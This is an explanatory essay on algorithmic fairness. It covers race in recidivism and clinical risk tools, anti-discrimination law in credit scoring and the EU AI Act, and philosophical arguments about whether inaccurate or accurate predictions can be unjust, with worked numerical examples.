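In 2020 Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp compared three ways of reducing racial imbalance in a risk tool for people under federal supervision in the United States. They used a matched sample of 67,784 Black and White people and predicted arrest for a violent crime. All the versions ranked people about equally well, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.72, but the correlation between race and score ranged from zero to 0.21. According to *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* (Purves and Davis, 2023), giving the algorithm access to race preserved its predictive value and minimised imbalances in error rates.

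This is good evidence that leaving race out of a model is not always the fairest choice, even by the standards of people worried about unequal errors. But the model was predicting arrest, so if it had access to race, it may have learned differences in policing as well as in behaviour.

Purves and Davis distinguish two ways of using race. An algorithm can have a separate "track" for each group, with different weights for the same features, or it can score everyone the same way and use a different cutoff for each group. Suppose police target Black people for drug arrests, so a drug conviction is a weaker predictor of future conduct for Black defendants. An algorithm with separate tracks might add two points per conviction for white defendants and one for Black defendants. If a white defendant and a Black defendant each have two convictions and six points from other features, the white defendant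 scores 10 and the Black defendant scores 8. If 10 counts as high-risk, the two get different labels only because of their race.

Separate tracks can in principle make predictions more accurate for both groups. A higher cutoff for Black defendants adds no accuracy, and Purves and Davis argue that it puts every white defendant at a relative disadvantage from the start. They leave open whether this disadvantage makes different cutoffs wrong.

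### Race in clinical tools

Doctors have long used formulas that adjust a patient's result for race, and many now want to remove these adjustments. The best-known case is kidney function, which laboratories estimate from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A formula from 2009 raised the estimate by 16% for Black patients. In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate is 20 or lower. A Black patient could therefore have an estimate of 21 and not qualify, when a white patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result would have qualified with an estimate of 18. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes how the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years.

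Opponents of race adjustment also argue that it can make the effects of injustice look natural. Lung-function tests compare a patient's breathing with a normal value, which the adjusted versions set lower for Black patients. If polluted air and poor housing explain part of the lower average, the adjustment treats damaged lungs as healthy. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that including race in a model can act as a "smoke screen" that draws attention away from the causes of poor health. They would include race only where there is evidence that it improves predictions.

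Defenders of using race can point to the diabetes example and to Zink and colleagues' study of colorectal cancer, where leaving race out would deny useful screening to the people it is supposed to protect. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons to exclude race, such as guarding against the belief that racial differences are biological, but stress that patients get worse care as a result.

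The arguments for and against using race are strongest for different tools. The diabetes model predicts whether someone has a disease, so researchers can test whether including race makes the prediction more accurate. A lung-function standard uses race to define what counts as healthy, so a close match with a group's average does not show that the standard is right. The direction of the adjustment matters too. According to KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a common heart-risk calculator estimates a higher risk for Black patients than for others with the same risk factors, which could lead doctors to overprescribe statins to them.

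Better measurements can help more than either keeping or removing race, as happened with the formula for estimating kidney function. When Lesley Inker and colleagues introduced a race-free formula in 2021, they compared its estimates with direct measurements. The old formula had typically overestimated kidney function by 3.7 units for Black patients and 0.5 for others. Removing race reversed the error for Black patients, to an underestimate of 3.6 units, and increased the overestimate for others to 3.9. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the race-free estimates more accurate and reduced the difference in error between the groups.

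By November 2026, medical practice had moved unevenly towards removing race from clinical tools. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have abandoned race-based tools. Even for the kidney formula, the most prominent case, McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) describes adoption of the 2021 version as uneven. Other tools have changed more slowly. A study cited by the trade magazine For The Record identified 48 calculators that used race, and only seven had dropped it. A coalition of Philadelphia health systems has removed race from four tools, including kidney and lung tests, according to Temple Health. In another group of institutions, eight chose to change their lung tests, and five were still planning the change in 2024, according to the DiMe Society.

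### What the law allows

The most accurate remedy may be illegal. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex or marital status. A lender can't add race to its model or use a separate model for each racial group. Lenders may use age in a statistically sound scoring system, within limits that protect older applicants. They also may not ask about race for most loans other than mortgages, which makes it hard to find out whether a model works equally well for all racial groups. Inferring race from addresses is a poor substitute, as the dispute over VantageScore showed.

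When American courts or prisons treat people differently by race, constitutional law usually requires the government to prove a compelling reason. Deborah Hellman has argued that separate tracks in a risk tool might escape this test, because race only determines which other facts the algorithm considers. Purves and Davis reply that race can decide a defendant's label directly, as in their example of the drug convictions. They think separate tracks might still pass the test, since the tracks can benefit every group.

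European Union law also forbids less favourable treatment because of race or sex, but allows some "positive action" to make up for past disadvantage. The EU's highest court has interpreted that exception narrowly. In one case it rejected a rule that gave women automatic preference over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. If judges viewed corrections to an algorithm as quotas, many of the corrections would be unlawful.

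Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that this is often the wrong comparison. A correction for faulty measurements or unequal accuracy need not favour anyone, because the uncorrected model was not neutral. They cite Breeze, a Dutch dating app whose developers asked the national human rights institute whether they could adjust their algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute replied that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze had a duty to act.

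The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires training data for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and hiring, to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. They must protect the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring.

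## Whether a less accurate prediction is itself unjust

If a lender turns away a reliable borrower because of a poor prediction, the decision may be unjust. It is less clear that the prediction could be unjust on its own, before anyone acts on it. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) argue that it can. Other philosophers think accuracy matters less than it seems, because even a perfectly accurate prediction can prolong an old injustice.

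### The case for predictive justice

Lazar and Stone's argument has four steps:

1. In an unjust society, people tend to design measurements and models around the better-off, whom they treat as normal. The results work less well for everyone else.
2. This poorer performance helps to keep the injustice going.
3. Developers could often avoid it.
4. Developers should therefore give priority to disadvantaged groups. A model is just only if nobody can improve its performance for those groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones.

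One reason for the priority is to help remedy past wrongs, and another is to avoid taking part in practices that sustain them.

This standard does not require equal accuracy. Levelling down doesn't help meet it, since worse predictions for group A don't improve B's. A model can also fail the standard when both groups have the same error. In the earlier learning-curve example, A and B had equal errors, but more records could have cut B's error by over a third.

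Lazar and Stone think the injustice is more serious when more of the shortfall in accuracy is avoidable, and when a state or a large technology company is responsible for the model. They also think a shortfall that comes from training on data from an unjust past is worse than an equal one with a harmless cause, because a developer who accepts it goes along with the original injustice and helps to extend it. Their example is exam-monitoring software that works worse for darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm.

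But an unjust past can also make a shortfall in accuracy harder to avoid. Blattner and Nelson suspect that disadvantaged borrowers are harder to predict because their incomes are less stable. If so, a model could satisfy the principle because nobody can improve it, even though the reason it performs poorly is deeply objectionable.

### How well the steps hold up

Lazar and Stone present it as an empirical claim that models work better for people who are better off. The evidence for this is good but not uniform. Credit scores rank minority applicants less accurately, and speech recognition makes more errors for Black speakers. But Chen and colleagues' hospital model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, and American counties often have access to more records of poor families' medical treatment than of richer families'.

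The county records also raise a problem for the second step, because fuller records can improve predictions about poor families while exposing more of them to investigation. Similarly, a neighbourhood that police already search too often may gain nothing from a model that directs officers there more accurately. *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* argues that the focus on racial bias has drawn attention away from who bears the burdens of policing, who benefits, and whether they consent.

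Lazar and Stone can reply that predictive justice is only one requirement. They say that just outcomes and procedures matter more, so a model could meet their standard and still be wrong to use. This reply defends the principle but weakens the argument for it, because when better predictions would deepen a group's disadvantage, the aim of not sustaining injustice is no reason to improve them. The only reason left is to remedy injustice, and it is hard to see how more effective surveillance would do that.

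The idea that developers can often avoid a shortfall has more support. Cofone, a legal scholar, argues that there is no sound basis for assuming a general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and that fairer hiring algorithms often predict better when judged by the right measures. Weerts and colleagues point out that giving extra weight to a minority's records can sometimes help that group without making anyone else worse off. But in Blattner and Nelson's credit data, neither extra weight nor separate models narrowed the gap. Closing it would have required new information, which costs money and may not exist.

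### How much decline is disproportionate?

The principle does not define how large a decline must be to count as disproportionate, and the choice of threshold matters a lot. In the earlier example with a single pooled slope, group A made up 90% of the population, and the outcome rose by 2 for each unit of a feature in A but did not change with it in B. Lowering the slope makes predictions more accurate for B but less accurate for A. The table shows the highest slope the principle would allow under three readings.

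| A decline for A is disproportionate if | Highest slope allowed | Added error: A | Added error: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's total loss exceeds B's total gain | 1.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 |
| A's average loss exceeds B's average gain | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A's average loss is more than twice B's average gain | 0.67 | 1.78 | 0.44 |

If the principle compares total gains and losses, ordinary training already satisfies it, because it minimises the average error and so stops at the point where any further gain for B would mean a larger total loss for A. Comparing group averages instead gives each member of B nine times the weight of a member of A, because A is nine times as large. Lazar and Stone's call for priority seems to rule out comparing totals, but it doesn't settle how much extra weight B's members should get.

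All three slopes would fail if the lender could give each group its own slope, which would add no error for either group. American law forbids this if the groups are racial, so a lender that obeys the law cannot avoid the shortfall, even though it is statistically avoidable.

### Can a prediction wrong anyone?

One objection is that only decisions can be unfair, since a score that nobody uses does no harm. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, finds it more natural to call decisions unfair than the predictions behind them. But he notes that some philosophers think beliefs can wrong people. For example, in 1995 the African American historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his club when a woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. On this view, her assumption that he was staff was objectionable even apart from the request. Lazar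 and Stone relate their theory to such wrongs of belief, called "doxastic" wrongs.

The comparison is limited because a model has no beliefs. Lazar and Stone have a better argument about who is responsible for what. People often justify a decision by pointing to the prediction behind it, which would be circular if we could judge the prediction only by the decisions it leads to. Lazar and Stone also worry that developers who adjust predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process. They want developers to test a model across a range of reasonable cutoffs and leave the choice to whoever has the authority to make it.

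This fits the first lending example well. The scores ranked A's borrowers much better than B's whichever cutoff the lender chose, so a developer could have noticed the problem and worked on it without knowing the cutoff. That is a good reason to hold developers responsible for accuracy, but it doesn't show that an unused prediction wrongs anyone. A model that nobody uses also does little to sustain injustice.

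### Hedden's coins

Some gaps in accuracy do not seem unjust. In Hedden's thought experiment, each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts heads if the labeled chance is above 50%. In the table, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, and a false positive is a wrong prediction of heads.

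| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, by chance of heads | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The algorithm is wrong twice as often in room B, although the base rates are equal. Hedden still considers it perfectly fair, because it ignores the rooms and no other method could predict as well. Of the eleven statistical criteria of fairness he examines, the algorithm meets only calibration. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, though violating one can still be evidence that something is wrong.

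Hedden concedes that the case is unrealistic, since nobody has oppressed people for being in room B and the room doesn't affect the coins. Lazar and Stone build their reply on these differences. They agree that the case involves no injustice, because the gap is a harmless artefact, nothing is at stake and there is no background injustice. But they think it would start to seem unfair if people played repeatedly for rewards and penalties, and more so if one room's members already suffered systematic injustice. Hedden disagrees that the payoffs would make it unfair, since chance alone would still decide who did badly.

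Lazar and Stone's principle is compatible with Hedden's case, however that dispute is settled. The labels already contain everything anyone can know about the coins, so nobody can improve the predictions for room B, and the algorithm meets their standard. Hedden's case is a strong objection to requiring equal accuracy, but Lazar and Stone don't require it.

The two views differ on a slightly changed version of the case. Suppose room B has five coins each with a 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% chance of heads, but someone has replaced the exact labels with rough ones. The 90% and 30% coins are all labeled 60%, and the 70% and 10% coins are all labeled 40%. The scores are still calibrated, and the algorithm still makes eight mistakes. With the original labels it would make four, the same as in room A. If restoring those labels is easy, the algorithm fails Lazar and Stone's standard. But it passes the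 only statistical test that Hedden accepts, although he allows that fairness may have other requirements.

### When accurate predictions prolong an injustice

Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, argues that equal accuracy is hard to measure and not enough for equal justice. Hellman gives one reason it is not enough. She holds that people have a duty not to compound injustice, which they do when they take an injustice, or its direct effects, as a reason to do something that makes the victim worse off.

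Hellman's clearest example is a life insurer that charges a victim of domestic abuse more because she is more likely to die. The higher price may accurately reflect her risk, but it adds a financial loss to the harm she has already suffered. Hellman thinks the insurer should charge her the ordinary rate and spread the cost among its customers. An insurer that did this alone might lose business to its rivals, so a law may be necessary, and many American states have one.

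Other reasons can outweigh this duty. A lender has good grounds for refusing people who are unlikely to repay, and Hellman accepts that her principle may change the result only for applicants just below the cutoff. She requires only the best available evidence, not proof, that injustice caused a particular person's low income, though weaker evidence makes the duty weaker.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that this is a separate wrong. He thinks other concerns explain why Hellman's examples are persuasive. The abuse victim is already badly off through no fault of her own, which is a reason not to burden her further, whether the cause was injustice or bad luck. The insurer also uses the abuse itself to set its price, which can suggest that it finds the abuse acceptable.

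Eidelson separates these concerns with the example of a prisoner whose experience of child abuse made him more prone to violence. The state refuses him early release because of a personality test that would predict violence just as well in a world without child abuse. Eidelson sees no special wrong in this, because he thinks the state owes the prisoner what it owes anyone else who is equally dangerous, badly off and responsible for their situation. In her published reply, Hellman keeps to her view and suggests that their intuitions may simply differ.

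Eidelson himself objects to such predictions because they prolong inequality. When inequality follows race or sex, it feeds stereotypes, isolates people and limits their children's opportunities. Choosing the applicants who would do best would extend this pattern even if the predictions were perfect. Imperfect predictions make it worse, because the disadvantaged people who would do best have less in common with people who succeeded in the past and so look less promising. Accuracy therefore has some moral importance, but only as a means of limiting this harm. Eidelson also accepts the awkward consequence that his argument would favour stricter lending rules if looser ones led many Black borrowers into foreclosure.

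Eidelson's criticism is convincing for features that would predict just as well without the injustice. It is less convincing for features that predict only because of the injustice, and he accepts that using those may be objectionable.

### Are two equally risky applicants alike?

Treating like cases alike is a basic requirement of fair procedure. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) argue that even an accurate model can fail to meet it. They describe a single mother whose career has suffered because she can't find affordable childcare, and a couple in a district that has poor schools and where lenders once refused to lend. A fourth applicant presents the same credit risk but has faced no such disadvantage. An accurate model gives all four the same score. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think the applicants differ in a morally relevant way, because injustice explains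 only some of their scores.

They conclude that a lender should not decide from the score alone. It should find out more, consider other options such as different loan terms, and offer a lower rate to applicants disadvantaged by injustice. When it can't tell how much injustice has affected someone, it should give them the benefit of the doubt. They respond to the worry that so much caution would paralyse lenders by arguing that avoiding injustice on a massive scale matters more than speed, and that a lender can approve loans while it gathers information.

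The proposal relies heavily on human judgement, but in Obermeyer and colleagues' study, doctors who could overrule the health-cost scores did little to correct them. Lenient terms can also hurt a borrower who then defaults, as in Eidelson's foreclosure example.

### Would it still be evidence in a just world?

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) compare two ways of deciding where to send police. One predicts crime from past crime records, while the other uses evenly placed cameras to find crimes as they happen. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, but the cameras seem less unfair. Loi and colleagues argue that neither Hellman nor Lazar and Stone can explain this difference, because both systems add to the burdens of the same neighbourhoods in the same unjust society.

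Loi and colleagues explain that in a just society, a camera would still show where a crime was happening, but past crime records would often lose their value as evidence, because segregation and poverty concentrate crime in certain places. To apply the test, an analyst identifies what makes the evidence informative, imagines a similar world where no injustice plays a part in that, and considers whether the evidence would still be informative there. If it would not, they advise caution in using it to punish or burden people, but see the same failure as a reason to use it to help them.

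This test differs from checking whether injustice caused the facts. Suppose a scarce drug works less well in people with diabetes, which is more common in some groups because of past injustice. Diabetes still passes the test, because the biological link would exist in any society. Low income may also predict poor results, but only because poorer patients struggle to attend appointments. It therefore fails the test, and the better response is to help those patients with transport rather than withhold the drug.

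The test depends on guesses about a hypothetical world. Loi and colleagues think reasonable confidence in those guesses is enough, and it may be for postcodes and credit risk. Other cases, such as criminal history, are harder. Loi and colleagues suggest that prior convictions might stop predicting crime in a society without racial discrimination, while Eidelson is sure that criminal history would still predict reoffending without any earlier injustice.

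### One thin credit file

A hypothetical lender approves anyone whose estimated ability to repay is above 0.5. Ability averages 0 in group A and −1 in group B, because discrimination has held down B's incomes. The lender's other data reveal this difference in averages even without group membership. One applicant from B has a true ability of 1.5 and a recorded score of 1.5. The applicant has one account on file, which gives the score a reliability of 0.5. With five accounts, its reliability would be 0.83.

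| Accounts on file | Estimate for someone from A with a score of 1.5 | Estimate for someone from B with a score of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.08 |

With one account each, the lender approves the applicant from A and refuses the one from B. With five, it approves both. A second applicant from B has a full file, which shows correctly that discrimination has left this person too poor to repay. The positions would give roughly these verdicts:

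| Position | Reliable applicant with a thin file | Applicant too poor to repay |
|---|---|---|
| Hedden | No unfairness shown, since the scores are calibrated | The same |
| Lazar and Stone | The model is unjust if the lender could readily get better information | No predictive injustice |
| Hellman | A reason against refusing | A reason against refusing, which the risk may outweigh |
| Eidelson | A loan would help to break the pattern of inequality | A loan might make things worse |
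| Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach | Benefit of the doubt while the lender finds out more | Better terms than an equally risky applicant without this history |
| Loi and colleagues | Caution about part of the estimate | No extra objection, since poverty would predict default anywhere |

The thin file's low reliability passes Loi and colleagues' test, because one account is weak evidence in any society. The estimate fails because it is 0.5 lower than it would be for someone from A with the same file, and that difference comes entirely from B's lower average. In a just world the averages would be equal, and the lender would approve the loan.

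Lazar and Stone's verdict on the first applicant depends on facts that a lender could investigate, such as whether rent payment data improves the ranking. Hellman would caution that discrimination can also affect whether someone pays rent on time. Better data can't settle the second applicant's case, because the lender's prediction is already correct. The disagreement is about what the lender owes someone whom injustice has made a bad risk.
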